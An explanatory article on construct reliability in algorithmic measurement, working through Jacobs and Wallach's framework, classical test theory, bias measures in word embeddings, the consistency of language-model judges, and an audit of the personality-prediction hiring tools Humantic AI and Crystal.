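# Construct reliability in algorithmic measurement: do similar inputs yield similar outputs?

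## Background: scoring what cannot be observed

Construct reliability is the extent to which a scoring procedure gives similar outputs for similar inputs, possibly at different times. The term comes from measurement theory, and reliability matters wherever people score something they cannot observe directly. School districts score teachers' effectiveness, courts score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and employers buy software that scores personality or suitability for a job. In each case, people have decided what counts as evidence and written a formula that turns it into a score. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) proposed in *Measurement and Fairness* that people who build or criticise such systems judge them as measuring instruments, using the tests that social scientists have long applied to exams and questionnaires.

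### From a construct to a score

A construct is an abstraction that researchers cannot observe directly and must therefore infer. A standard example is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to other people. Researchers infer it from attributes they can record, such as income, wealth, education and occupation. An operationalization is the concrete procedure they choose to represent the construct, and the simplest one here is to treat a person's income as their status. In the draft textbook *Pragmatic Social Measurement*, Lauderdale (2022) calls a single stand-in like this a proxy variable and gives house value as a proxy for household wealth.

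A measurement model is a statistical model that links a construct to observable data and so produces a score. Even a model that measures status from income alone contains two assumptions. The first is that a person's status, s, is the same quantity as their actual income, i, so s = i. The second is that the income on record, î, is free of error, so î = i. Together, these assumptions imply that a person's status equals their recorded income, s = î.

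Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Jacobs and Wallach point out that income could just as well relate to status by i = 4s², or could vary randomly around status. Under s = i, the step from an income of 20,000 to 40,000 is worth as much status as the step from 120,000 to 140,000. Under i = 4s², the lower step is worth about 29 units of status and the upper one about 14. Both formulas rank people in the same order but put different distances between them. An analyst who has only income records cannot tell which formula is right, because nobody has a list of true statuses to check against.

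Some errors remain whatever formula is used. Jacobs and Wallach mention an artist with significant wealth and a low income, whose socioeconomic status should be scored higher than income alone would suggest. A clerk can look up the artist's income on ten different days and get the same correct figure, and the same misleading score, each time. People easily overlook this error once the column of incomes is labeled "socioeconomic status". Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms critics attribute to algorithmic systems result from mismatches between a construct and its operationalization.

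### Why averaging works, and when it does not

Height is an easier case, since most people think of it as something a ruler measures directly. It still calls for decisions. Shoes do not normally count, though they may matter to someone designing a doorway, and for a person who uses a wheelchair sitting height may be the relevant quantity. Once that is settled, Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as the true height plus an error:

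ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the person's true height, ĥₙ is the n-th reading, and εₙ is the error in that reading, which might come from a tilted ruler, coarse markings or a misreading. A measurement error model consists of an equation of this form and an assumption about the errors, usually that they follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance σ².

Now take N readings of the same person and average them:

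average reading = h + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N) / N

The true height h is the same in every reading, so the average reading equals h plus the average error. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, their average converges to the distribution's mean, b, by the law of large numbers. The average reading therefore converges to h + b, which equals h only when b is zero. Taking four times as many readings halves the typical scatter of the average, σ/√N, but does not change b.

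The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives an example in which a teacher asks students their ages, but each student first flips a coin and adds a year for heads or subtracts a year for tails. Every answer is wrong, but if each student repeats the exercise ten times, the mean of the ten answers will typically miss the true age by only about four months, and the error keeps shrinking with more repetitions. If students instead add a year for heads and give their true age for tails, the mean of a thousand answers from one student will still be about six months too high.

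Real data can behave like the altered coin. For *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Toma and colleagues (2008) brought 80 New York users of dating websites, 40 men and 40 women, into a laboratory, measured their heights without shoes, and compared the results with their profiles. The men's profiles overstated their height by 0.57 inches on average and the women's by 0.03. A later passage gives 0.51 and 0.17 inches, a smaller gap between the sexes. Toma and colleagues reasoned that if ordinary measurement error caused the discrepancies, overstatements and understatements should have been equally common. They were not, and the men's errors tended to be overstatements.

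Jacobs and Wallach cite this study as evidence that men are more likely than women to overstate their height and that they overstate it by more. The evidence for the second claim is good, but the evidence for the first is weaker. A height that was off by more than half an inch was given by 55 percent of the men and 41.5 percent of the women, and with so few people Toma and colleagues found no reliable difference between those proportions. In an earlier report on the same 80 people, *The Truth about Lying in Online Dating Profiles*, Hancock, Toma and Ellison also warned that the sample was small and self-selected. The average discrepancy was slight, about 1 percent of a person's height.

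For the error model, the pattern of the errors matters more than their size. An estimate of male users' average height based on their profiles will be about half an inch too high, even with a million profiles. Using the profiles to compare men with women will exaggerate the difference in height. A man who overstates his height on one website will presumably enter the same figure on the next, so his reports may agree perfectly with one another.

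### Random and systematic error

In metrology, the science of measurement, the total error of a reading is the sum of a random and a systematic component. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines random error as the component that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner" and systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Anyone who knows the systematic error can subtract it from the reading.

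Subtracting a fixed amount corrects a ruler that reads half an inch high for everyone, but it works less well on the dating profiles. Taking 0.57 inches off every man's reported height would correct the men's average. However, about 45 percent of the men had reported their height to within half an inch, and all of them would then appear shorter than they are.

Repeating a measurement reveals random error but usually not systematic error. The British astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose timings of stars disagreed with his own. Later investigators found that observers differ consistently in how long they take to record a star's passage, a difference that became known as the personal equation. An observer would never have noticed his own delay by repeating his timings; he had to compare them with someone else's.

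The episode also shows that whether an error counts as systematic or as scatter depends on what changes between measurements. Suppose each nurse in a clinic has her own ruler, and each ruler is off by a different small amount. If one nurse measures a patient ten times, her ruler's error is the same in every reading and counts as systematic. If ten nurses measure the patient once each, their rulers' errors become part of the scatter. Lauderdale notes that when each person has been measured only once, an analyst cannot tell errors that would recur for the same person from errors that would change on a second measurement.

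Reliability concerns random error, while validity concerns systematic error. Validity is the extent to which scores mean what people say they mean and are fit for their use. Jacobs and Wallach compare the two to statistical properties of estimators, citing *Measurement*, Jackman's (2008) handbook chapter for political scientists. Construct reliability is roughly like precision, the inverse of variance, since a precise estimator produces nearly the same estimate each time. Construct validity is roughly like unbiasedness, since an unbiased estimator's estimates centre on the true value.

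The word "roughly" is needed. Lauderdale uses validity to cover the whole error and measures invalidity by the mean square error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Suppose one ruler has no bias but its readings typically stray by an inch, while another strays by only a tenth of an inch but reads an inch too high. Their mean square errors are 1.00 and 1.01 square inches, so Lauderdale would call them about equally invalid, whereas Jacobs and Wallach would call the first unreliable and the second invalid. Their distinction is more helpful to someone who has to repair the rulers, because the remedies differ. Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish seven aspects of validity, which cover much more than an offset, and no single correction to the income figures would solve the problem of the artist with the low income.

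### The reliability coefficient

To put a number on reliability, psychologists move from one person to a population. Each person's observed score x is the sum of a true score t and a random error e, and in the classical theory the errors are unrelated to the true scores. The variances then add up, so that var(x) = var(t) + var(e), and the reliability coefficient is the true-score part of the total:

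reliability = var(t) / var(x)

The reliability coefficient runs from 0, where the scores are all random error, to 1, where they contain none. If the true heights in a group have a standard deviation of 3 inches and the ruler's errors have a standard deviation of 1 inch, the coefficient is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the ruler's errors also have a standard deviation of 3 inches, it drops to 0.5.

Nobody can observe t, so the formula looks useless at first. The way round is to measure everyone twice, with two equivalent measurements that share the same true scores and have errors of the same variance, unrelated to each other:

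x₁ = t + e₁ and x₂ = t + e₂

cov(x₁, x₂) = var(t), because t is all that the two have in common

corr(x₁, x₂) = var(t) / √(var(x₁) · var(x₂)) = var(t) / var(x)

The correlation between the two sets of observed scores thus estimates a ratio that contains an unobservable quantity. This requires assuming that the two measurements are equivalent. As *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* explains, two measurements supply three known numbers (two variances and a covariance), while the unrestricted model has ten unknowns. Assuming equivalence makes the problem solvable, but checking that assumption requires four or more measurements.

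If the two errors do share something, their covariance adds to the numerator and the correlation comes out too high. In the dating profiles, for example, a man who adds an inch to his height on two websites would make the same error twice, and that inch would become part of his true score in the calculation. An offset that is identical for everyone is even harder to detect, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any correlation.

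The term "true score" is therefore misleading. In the classical theory it means the average that a person's scores would approach if the same procedure were repeated many times, and that average need not be the truth about the person. The textbook chapter gives the example of a worker who sexes chicks with 95 percent accuracy, recording a male as 1 and a female as 0. Because every mistake records the opposite sex, repeated readings average 0.95 for a male and 0.05 for a female, rather than the correct values of 1 and 0. Whenever a system sorts people into two classes and sometimes errs, its errors similarly shift each class's average toward the other class's value.

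### Where the concepts come from

The idea of treating a judgement as a true value plus an error came into the study of people from astronomy. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested treating the average mark that competent critics would give an essay as its true mark, and their departures from that average as errors. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them, and proposed taking two or more independent series of observations to find out by how much.

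Educational testing made all this routine because schools attach consequences to scores. *Tests as Measurements* (National Research Council, 1999) discusses tests that decide whether American pupils move up a grade or graduate. It describes reliability as the stability or reproducibility of results, and validity as concerning what a test measures and what anyone may conclude from it. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018), a guide from the testing organisation ETS, defines reliability as consistency across occasions, editions of a test or raters.

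The construct entered the theory later. Bandalos (2018) explains in *Validity* that psychologists first judged a test by its correlation with an outside criterion, such as later job success, but this was difficult for attributes that had no adequate criterion. The American Psychological Association's 1954 recommendations named construct validity as one of four types of validity, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea at length in 1955. Jane Loevinger argued in 1957 that construct validity was scientifically the whole of validity, and by 1989 Samuel Messick had gathered nearly every kind of evidence under it. The National Research Council even treats reliability as one aspect of validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat the two as separate, as political scientists such as Jackman do when they assess the quality of inferences from a measurement model.

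Computer science took little from any of this. According to Jacobs and Wallach, computer scientists have judged models mainly by out-of-sample prediction, which means fitting a model on some cases and checking how well it predicts the recorded outcomes of others. This approach treats the recorded outcome as the target. The documentation of COMPAS, a risk assessment product used in American courts, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, and a model that predicts arrests well will do well on held-out arrest records even if arrests track crimes only loosely. Out-of-sample prediction also reveals little about reliability, because each held-out person normally goes through the model once and there is no second score to compare with the first. Random error in the scores lowers predictive accuracy, but an analyst who sees only the overall accuracy cannot separate that error from the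 other reasons predictions fail.

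## What Jacobs and Wallach ask of a measurement model

In section 3.1 of *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach treat construct reliability as the question of whether a measurement model produces similar outputs when it receives similar inputs, possibly at different points in time.

Psychologists usually distinguish several kinds of reliability, but Jacobs and Wallach keep only test-retest reliability, which is the agreement between measurements of the same thing at different times, assuming the thing has not changed. In their example, a person's recorded height varies from one day to the next, and someone who investigates may find that the measurements included the person's shoes. They can notice the problem without knowing the person's true height. But if the person wore the same boots every day, the readings would be steady even though they included the boots.

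Jacobs and Wallach add that the construct itself may have changed between measurements. An adult's height hardly changes from Monday to Tuesday, but a teacher can become more effective over a year, and no independent record shows by how much. The same difficulty arises with their other examples of a teacher whose rating jumped from one year to the next and of Universal Credit, a British benefits system that took one month's wages as a measure of income.

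### From "same" to "similar"

Jacobs and Wallach worded the question differently in the draft they circulated in 2019. They asked whether the same input would reliably yield the same output, and whether someone who reran a model immediately, the next day, or on a similar test set would get similar results. They were already considering similarity, but between whole test sets rather than individual people's records.

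The draft also listed causes of unreliability, most of them software faults. One was numerical instability, in which rounding errors grow into large differences in the output. Another was failure to converge, in which the procedure for fitting a model stops before reaching a solution. A third was strong dependence on the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of pseudo-random choices. Jacobs and Wallach complained that developers seldom report clearly how sensitive their models are to such problems, or to a few outliers in the training data. Developers can check for all of these without having people take a test twice.

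In a footnote to the draft, Jacobs and Wallach went further and wrote that accurate prediction on withheld data from the same distribution as the training data establishes reliability. This is too strong, because a model can predict well on average and still give a minority very different scores on a second run.

The change to "similar" brought the question closer to how people use these systems. Identical inputs are rare outside a laboratory. A teacher has different pupils each year, and an applicant may send a résumé as a PDF to one employer and as a Word file to another. If a system scored the two files differently, that would not count against its reliability under the 2019 wording, because the files are not identical, but under the 2021 wording the difference would need explaining.

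Testing whether similar inputs yield similar outputs requires someone to judge what counts as similar. Comparing two files byte by byte shows whether they are the same, but not whether they are similar, because small differences can matter a great deal. For example, "holds a nursing licence" and "holds no nursing licence" differ by one short word. The outputs need a judgement too, since a gap of three points may be trivial on one scale and decide a job on another. Jacobs and Wallach recognise this problem elsewhere in the paper, when they discuss individual fairness and call the similarity of two people an essentially contested construct. A developer who dislikes the result of a reliability test can always reply that the two inputs were not similar enough.

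### Programs that pass too easily

Write f(x) for the score that a program gives to an input x. A program is deterministic if the input alone fixes the output, so that

if x = x′, then f(x) = f(x′)

This holds whatever f computes. For example, hiring software could use a hash function, an arbitrary but fixed rule, to turn the characters of a résumé file into a number from 0 to 100. The scores would mean nothing, yet running the software twice on the same file would always give the same score. An auditor who asked the 2019 question would therefore learn only that the program is deterministic. Asking the 2021 question would reveal the problem, because adding a blank line to the résumé would produce an unrelated score.

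Developers can also make a program deterministic by fixing its random seed. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, discuss a similar case, in which a researcher downloads a word embedding that has already been trained. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which an algorithm learns from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Training involves random choices, so the finished numbers are one random draw among many possible ones. Reliability is therefore still worth testing, even though the numbers are the same every time the embedding is downloaded. Du and colleagues call this "fixed randomness", a phrase they take from Hellrich and Hahn. Similarly, an employer who fixes the seed of a hiring model makes the result of one draw permanent for each applicant,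 so an error that would have counted as random across seeds is now systematic.

Systems built on language models can give the same text different scores because they often choose their words partly at random. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes a test in which an automated judge scored 57 clinical interactions twice under the same configuration. The two scores matched in 81 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the quality being judged. For such systems, it is worth checking whether identical inputs yield identical outputs before asking whether similar inputs yield similar ones.

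Suppose the hiring software instead gave every applicant a score of 50. It would satisfy both wordings, under any definition of similarity and any tolerance for differences, because every input would yield the same output, but it would be useless. We therefore also need to ask whether different inputs yield different outputs.

The reliability coefficient already takes into account whether true scores differ, because its numerator is their variance. For the constant program, which gives every input the same score, var(t) and var(x) are both zero, so the coefficient is 0/0, which is undefined. If a small fault makes the scores vary between 49.9 and 50.1, the variance of the true scores is still zero and the coefficient becomes 0. An auditor who counted how often scores stayed within a point of each other would report complete agreement for the same data.

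Real instruments can come close to this. Suppose a program labels the same 50 people as high or low risk twice. It labels 44 people low both times, while three go from high to low and three from low to high. The two runs agree on 88 percent of the people, but the label "high risk" carries no repeatable information, because everyone who received it in one run was labeled low risk in the other.

The judge in *Toward AI epidemiology* produced a result of this kind. Its two runs gave the same risk level in 88 percent of cases, the highest agreement of its three scores, but the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was only 0.16. ICCs are reliability coefficients that compare the differences between the things scored with the total variation in the scores. For how well the advice fitted with policy, agreement was slightly lower, at 84 percent, but the ICC was 0.83. A judge that gave nearly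 every case the same risk level would produce this contrast.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used two language models to score messages from group discussions on several qualities. On two of these, the content of a message's justifications and its respect for groups, the models gave the same score very often, but the ICC was relatively low. The paper explains that most messages received the same score, which left little variance for a correlation-based statistic. That explanation is correct, but it does not show that the models measure these qualities well. Either the messages really were alike, or the models could not tell them apart. Scoring some messages that clearly differ in respectfulness would show which is true.

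Jacobs and Wallach could reply that the constant program would still fail on validity, because scores that never vary cannot agree with other measures of suitability for a job or predict anything. That is true, but an auditor then learns very little from a pass on the reliability question alone. The two questions together don't help much either. Software that scores applicants by the number of letters in their surname passes both, since it gives the same result when the file format changes and gives different people different scores. An auditor could rule it out only with an argument about what the scores mean.

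### Two kinds of reliability left out

Social scientists commonly test two other kinds of reliability. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different raters, human or machine, on the same task. Internal consistency, which Jacobs and Wallach call inter-item reliability, is agreement among the items that make up one measure, such as the questions in a questionnaire. They explain in footnote 4 why they set both aside. They had found no fairness-related harms that a check of internal consistency would have revealed. They had conceded in the 2019 draft that inter-rater reliability matters for the data that go into a system, but said it may not be available in the settings they consider. For example, a school district that buys a teacher rating receives one number from one formula, so it has no raters to compare.

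These reasons are practical, and the one about internal consistency is weaker than it may look. Critics can trace a harm to inconsistent items only if somebody has examined the items. If few developers examine them, there would probably be no known cases even if such harms were common.

Du and colleagues tested all three kinds on one class of instrument, and their results show what each check can find. They studied measures of gender bias in word embeddings, and like Jacobs and Wallach, whom they cite, they treat bias as something that researchers must infer. To score a word such as "poetry", a researcher picks a pair of gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", and applies a scoring rule. One of the commonest rules is

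bias(w) = cos(w, m) − cos(w, f)

where w, m and f are the vectors of the scored word, the male word and the female word. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive score means that "poetry" lies nearer to "father" than to "mother". Another rule, called RIPA, measures how far the word's vector extends along the direction that separates the male word from the female one. The neighbourhood bias metric takes the 100 words nearest to the scored word, counts those that lean male, subtracts those that lean female and divides by 100.

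Du and colleagues trained embeddings on three bodies of text, two from Reddit forums about science and history and one from Wikipedia. They ran two training algorithms on each text, with 32 random seeds per combination, producing 192 embeddings. They used 23 gendered pairs to score word lists ranging from 76 occupations to the whole vocabulary.

They measured test-retest reliability by comparing scores across random seeds. Most words and most gendered pairs had an ICC above 0.6 under every scoring rule. Scores for rare words were less reliable. In the embeddings that one algorithm learned from Wikipedia, 0.01 percent of the 10,000 most common English words had an ICC below 0.5, compared with 0.1 percent of the full vocabulary. Singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" also gave more consistent scores than plural ones. The scoring rule explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in reliability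 between words, while the training algorithm explained 18 percent.

It is unclear what the seeds varied in that last result. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a bias score changes with the seed, the measure may be unreliable, or the seed may have changed how much bias the model learned. It notes that D'Amour and colleagues and Aribandi and colleagues both found low consistency across seeds in BERT, a language model that represents words in context. The caveat about a changed construct therefore applies to differences between seeds as well as to changes over time.

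To test internal consistency, Du and colleagues checked whether the words within each of six themes showed similar bias. Each theme had eight words, and the mathematics theme included "algebra", "geometry" and "calculus". They used Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that rises as the items of a measure vary together, and most themes reached the usual threshold of 0.7. But the mathematics words agreed well in the science forum and poorly in the history forum, where the result also depended heavily on the algorithm and scoring rule. Retraining with new seeds would not necessarily reveal this, because an average over eight words can be very stable even when the words disagree. A researcher comparing the two forums' bias about mathematics would then get stable scores that do not measure quite the same thing.

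The worst results came from the test of inter-rater reliability, in which Du and colleagues treated the three scoring rules as raters. The rules agreed poorly for most words and gendered pairs. Yet the scores from any two rules correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92 across words, which most researchers would call close agreement. The choice of statistic may explain part of this difference. A correlation is unaffected by differences in spread, but they lower the form of ICC used here. If one rule's scores were exactly ten times another's, the correlation would be 1 and the ICC about 0.2, unless the analyst first put the scores on a common scale. Du and colleagues suggest that the rules may capture very different aspects of bias. The high correlations make that harder to accept for the three rules as a whole, though it could still be true for individual words.

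### The best defence of the narrow definition

Van der Wal and colleagues object to calling this a test of inter-rater reliability, a term they reserve for independent raters who follow shared instructions. If the scoring rules were raters, their only instruction would be to rate how biased the model is, and disagreement would be unsurprising with an instruction that vague. In their view, the rules are separate instruments, and the comparison tests convergent validity, which is whether measures meant to capture the same construct agree.

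This helps Jacobs and Wallach considerably. Their framework includes convergent validity among its seven aspects of validity, so a researcher who followed the whole framework would have made the comparison that gave Du and colleagues their most worrying result, but under a different heading. Van der Wal and colleagues also discuss a fourth kind of reliability, parallel-form reliability, which is agreement between versions of a test that its designers meant to be equivalent. In their example, a language model receives the same test item with differently worded instructions. These instructions are similar inputs in a plain sense, so the 2021 question covers them too, without another name.

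Internal consistency is also a poor goal by itself. Van der Wal and colleagues observe that a test made only of copies of one item would be perfectly consistent. A developer who drops every item that disagrees with the rest may measure a small part of the construct very consistently. Du and colleagues did not show that the mismatched mathematics words had harmed anyone, so their finding does not contradict footnote 4.

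The defence works less well for human raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports on three experts who rated AI responses to mental health questions. The ICC for a single expert was 0.269, meaning that differences between the responses accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation in the ratings. Agreement was lowest, at 0.087, on whether a response kept proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed because they held different views about what an AI system should do for people in distress, not because they were careless. Where one scored high, the others tended to score low.

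An expert with a settled view may well give the same rating next month, so a retest could find nothing wrong with any of the three experts' ratings. Someone has to compare the experts to discover that they disagree, even if a disagreement of principle concerns the meaning of the construct and therefore belongs to validity, as Jacobs and Wallach would probably argue. A company that trained a safety filter on one expert's ratings would build in that expert's view, and a test-retest check of the filter would not reveal this. The case for leaving out internal consistency has a similar weakness. A developer considering content validity, which concerns whether a measure covers the relevant parts of a construct, might notice a badly matched item, but mainly by thinking about theory, whereas alpha can be computed from scores the developer already has.

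The omission is therefore defensible in a classification but unwise in a checklist. Comparing raters may not apply when one formula turns records into a score. But when people supply the ratings or many items make up the score, the extra checks take little effort and can find faults that a retest misses.

### What later researchers kept

Most researchers who took up the framework widened its definition of reliability. In *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) worked from the 2019 draft to build a measure of how far a search engine answers gender-stereotyped queries with documents that lean the same way. The measure relies on a word embedding, so they tested its reliability by recomputing it with embeddings learned from different texts and by different methods. Changing the training text goes well beyond measuring the same thing twice, but it fits the draft's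 concern with how much a measure depends on its implementation.

Bommasani and Liang (2022) write in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that they "closely follow" the 2021 paper, and their six tests of validity largely do. Their two tests of reliability are agreement between human annotators and what they call sensitivity; they do not include test-retest. They take annotator agreement from Jackman, and Jacobs and Wallach had left it out. Five researchers judged 40 passages of text, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sensitivity test checks whether scores stay stable when word lists or steps in the calculation change. Bommasani and Liang say that, to their knowledge, this is not a standard criterion in measurement modeling. It resembles asking whether similar inputs yield similar outputs, since a researcher could reasonably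 have picked either word list.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) keep the narrow definition in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of using language models to judge the output of other models. Following the 2021 paper, they present construct reliability as the stability of scores over time. But the existing work they describe on the reliability of such judges includes studies of whether small stylistic changes to a prompt alter the verdict, and those studies vary the wording as well as the time of measurement.

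Researchers who start from other sources tend to list more kinds of reliability. *SPHERE* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations of systems that people use together with AI, includes stability over time, equivalence between versions of an evaluation and internal consistency. It takes these from a review by Drost and cites Bandalos for the underlying concepts. Wallach and Jacobs have since focused on validity. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for evaluating generative AI and cites the 2021 paper, offers seven "lenses" for questioning a measurement, all of which are kinds of validity.

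## Deciding which inputs count as similar, with an audit of hiring software

To test a system for construct reliability, a tester needs a list of input changes that should not affect the score. Each entry is a facet, a condition that can differ between two measurements of the same thing, such as the date, the file format or the wording of a prompt. The tester varies one facet, holds the others as constant as possible and compares the scores. The hardest part is drawing up the list. If it is too long, a sound system will fail for responding to information it should use, and if it is too short, a bad system will pass.

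A facet can belong on the list because of what the construct means. Saving a résumé as a PDF does not change how extraverted the applicant is, so an extraversion score should not depend on the file format. A facet can also belong there because the vendor already treats the alternatives as interchangeable. If hiring software puts all applicants in one ranked list but scores some from a résumé and others from a LinkedIn profile, the vendor has assumed that the two sources give comparable scores. The vendor cannot then consistently object that résumés and LinkedIn profiles are not really similar.

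In either case the tester has to know what the vendor claims to measure. In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) recommend that auditors trace how an idea such as skill or personality became a construct in a hiring system, and use that history to guide the technical inspection.

A drawback of relying on the vendor's own assumptions is that a vendor can pass more easily by promising less. A company could warn that scores from different sources are not comparable, and a gap between them would no longer count against it. But it would then have to give up the single ranked list, which is probably one of the things its customers are paying for.

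### Four changes, from weak to strong

The weakest test is an identical rerun, in which the tester submits the same file twice. This requires no judgement about similarity and measures only the variation that the software itself adds. Even a hash function would pass, so passing is little evidence of reliability. A failure is much more informative, because the input cannot explain the difference between the outputs.

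Converting the file to another format is slightly more demanding. The words stay the same, but the program that extracts them may run two columns together or lose a heading. The tester also has to judge that the layout carries no information about the construct, which is a safe assumption for extraversion but not for a graphic designer's skill.

Taking the same facts from a different source is a larger change. A résumé and a LinkedIn profile from the same week describe the same jobs and degrees, but people write them at different lengths and for different readers. A tester could hardly prove that the two contain equal evidence about personality, so the main justification for this facet is that the vendor compares them.

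The most demanding test uses material that the person produced later. The wording, the facts, the software and the person may all have changed by then. The tester has to assume that the construct stayed the same.

It makes sense to run the tests in this order because if rerunning the same file changes scores by three points, a three-point gap between two file formats is no evidence that the format matters.

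### What makes a change a fair test

Write e(x) for the evidence that an input x contains about the construct, with f(x) again as its score. What a tester can reasonably demand is that

if e(x) = e(x′), then f(x) ≈ f(x′)

A change that alters the evidence about the construct is therefore not a fair test of reliability. Adding a nursing licence to a résumé, for example, should change the applicant's score for suitability as a nurse, so counting the difference in scores as error would penalise the software for responding correctly.

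A tool can also fail by giving steady scores when inputs differ in the quality being measured. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), an audit of hiring software, mentions an automated phone interview that gave high marks for competence in English to a candidate who was speaking German or Chinese. The score stayed high even though changing the language removed nearly all the evidence of competence in English.

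Retesting a person at a later date does not fit the formula exactly, because a new interview or an updated profile contains new evidence. It is still a fair check on the claim to measure a lasting trait, since both inputs are samples of evidence about a trait that the tester assumes has not changed. But some disagreement between the outputs comes from what the person happened to mention each time, so the test cannot show whether the software treats a given document consistently.

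The value of e in the formula also depends on a judgement about which differences between inputs matter. Suppose an applicant pays an editor to improve the prose of a résumé without changing the jobs, dates or qualifications. Better prose looks like evidence of competence for a job writing advertisements, so a higher score may be right, but it isn't evidence of competence at driving a forklift, so the score for that job should not change. Because the same two versions of the résumé are compared for both jobs, a calculation on the text alone, such as counting changed words or comparing vectors, cannot rate them "similar" for the driver and "different" for the copywriter. A developer could train a classifier on people's opinions about which edits matter for which jobs, but the judgement would then come from those opinions.

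Many jobs fall between these two. A warehouse manager writes some emails, and reasonable people will disagree about how well good prose predicts performance in the rest of the job. Authorship matters too, since good prose may be evidence of competence if the applicant wrote it, but not if an editor or a language model did. In such cases, a tester can state which view of the construct the test assumes and report the disputed change separately from the undisputed ones.

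Software that infers personality from text relies on the vendor's theory that people's choice of words reveals their traits. Under that theory, a reworded résumé contains different evidence, so rewording is not a neutral change. Rhea and colleagues did not change the wording of the résumés.

### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea and colleagues tested two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, that predicted job seekers' personalities from résumés and social media profiles. Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users on its website, and Crystal claimed on its site that 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies used its product. Neither company distinguished use in hiring from other uses, such as sales. Both advertised accuracy of 80 percent or more without explaining how they had measured it. Rhea and colleagues published a second account of their tests in a journal article, *An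 external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (2022).

Both products gave scores for the four traits in DiSC, a commercial personality test: Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness (which Humantic AI called Calculativeness). The DiSC website does not recommend the test for screening applicants. Humantic AI scored each trait from 0 to 10, while Crystal divided 100 points among the four. Humantic AI also scored the Big Five, the set of traits that academic psychologists use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It reversed the neuroticism scale and renamed it Emotional Stability. Employers could rank candidates by how closely their scores matched an ideal profile.

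The auditors tested three assumptions that the products depended on: that scores stay stable when the file type or another detail irrelevant to the job changes, that they stay stable across sources the vendor treats as interchangeable, and that the same input gets the same score at different times. The auditors took no position on whether personality is a meaningful construct or predicts performance at work.

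For the last assumption, they distinguished two dates that a simple retest would not separate: algorithm-time, when the software scores the input, and participant-time, when the person produces it. Scoring one old résumé in March and again in April varies only algorithm-time. Scoring someone's LinkedIn profile in January and again in August varies both, because the person may have edited the profile and the company may have updated the software.

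The argument for including participant-time is the weakest. Neither company told customers how long a score remained valid, and the auditors interpreted this omission as encouraging customers to compare old scores with new ones. An employer who keeps résumés on file might well do that. Still, omitting an expiry date is a weaker commitment to comparable scores than ranking résumés and LinkedIn profiles together.

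The auditors recruited 94 graduate students in computing, data science and engineering at New York University. Of these, 89 submitted résumés, 92 gave LinkedIn addresses and 32 gave Twitter handles. The students' average age was 26, 60 percent were men, and 64 percent named English as their primary language. For each facet, the auditors prepared a pair of inputs that differed, as far as possible, only in that facet. To test the effect of a LinkedIn link, for example, they removed the name, contact details and links from each résumé, then left one copy without a link and put the person's LinkedIn address at the top of another.

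They compared the two sets of scores in three ways. Spearman's rank correlation shows whether people keep the same order on a trait, and the auditors set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows whether one version of the input tends to produce higher scores than the other. Total change adds up how far all of a person's scores moved and divides by the largest movement possible. For Crystal this was

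total change = (|ΔD| + |ΔI| + |ΔS| + |ΔC|) / 200

where each Δ is the change in one DiSC trait. The divisor is 200 because the four scores always sum to 100, so at most 100 points can leave some traits and arrive at others. If a person's Steadiness rises by 30, the other three traits must lose 30 between them, and the total change is at least 60/200, or 0.3.

Rank correlation alone would miss a constant offset between the two sets of scores. If every LinkedIn profile scored two points above the same person's résumé, an employer who mixed the two sources would favour everyone scored from LinkedIn.

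### What changed the scores

The table gives the rank correlations that Rhea and colleagues reported, from the least stable trait to the most stable.

| What differed between the two runs | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, rerun at once | identical scores | all above 0.95 |
| Nothing, rerun after 31 days | identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| File format | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
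| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | −0.310 to 0.297 (27 résumés with no link) |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |
| Twitter account, 7 to 9 months later | not applicable | no change |

Crystal gave identical scores when the auditors resubmitted the same text, both immediately and a month later. But scores for plain text and PDF versions of the same résumés had a correlation of only 0.822 for Dominance and 0.826 for Influence. Steadiness (0.918) and Conscientiousness (0.911) stayed above the minimum overall, though both fell below it among the 33 women and among the 56 people whose primary language was English.

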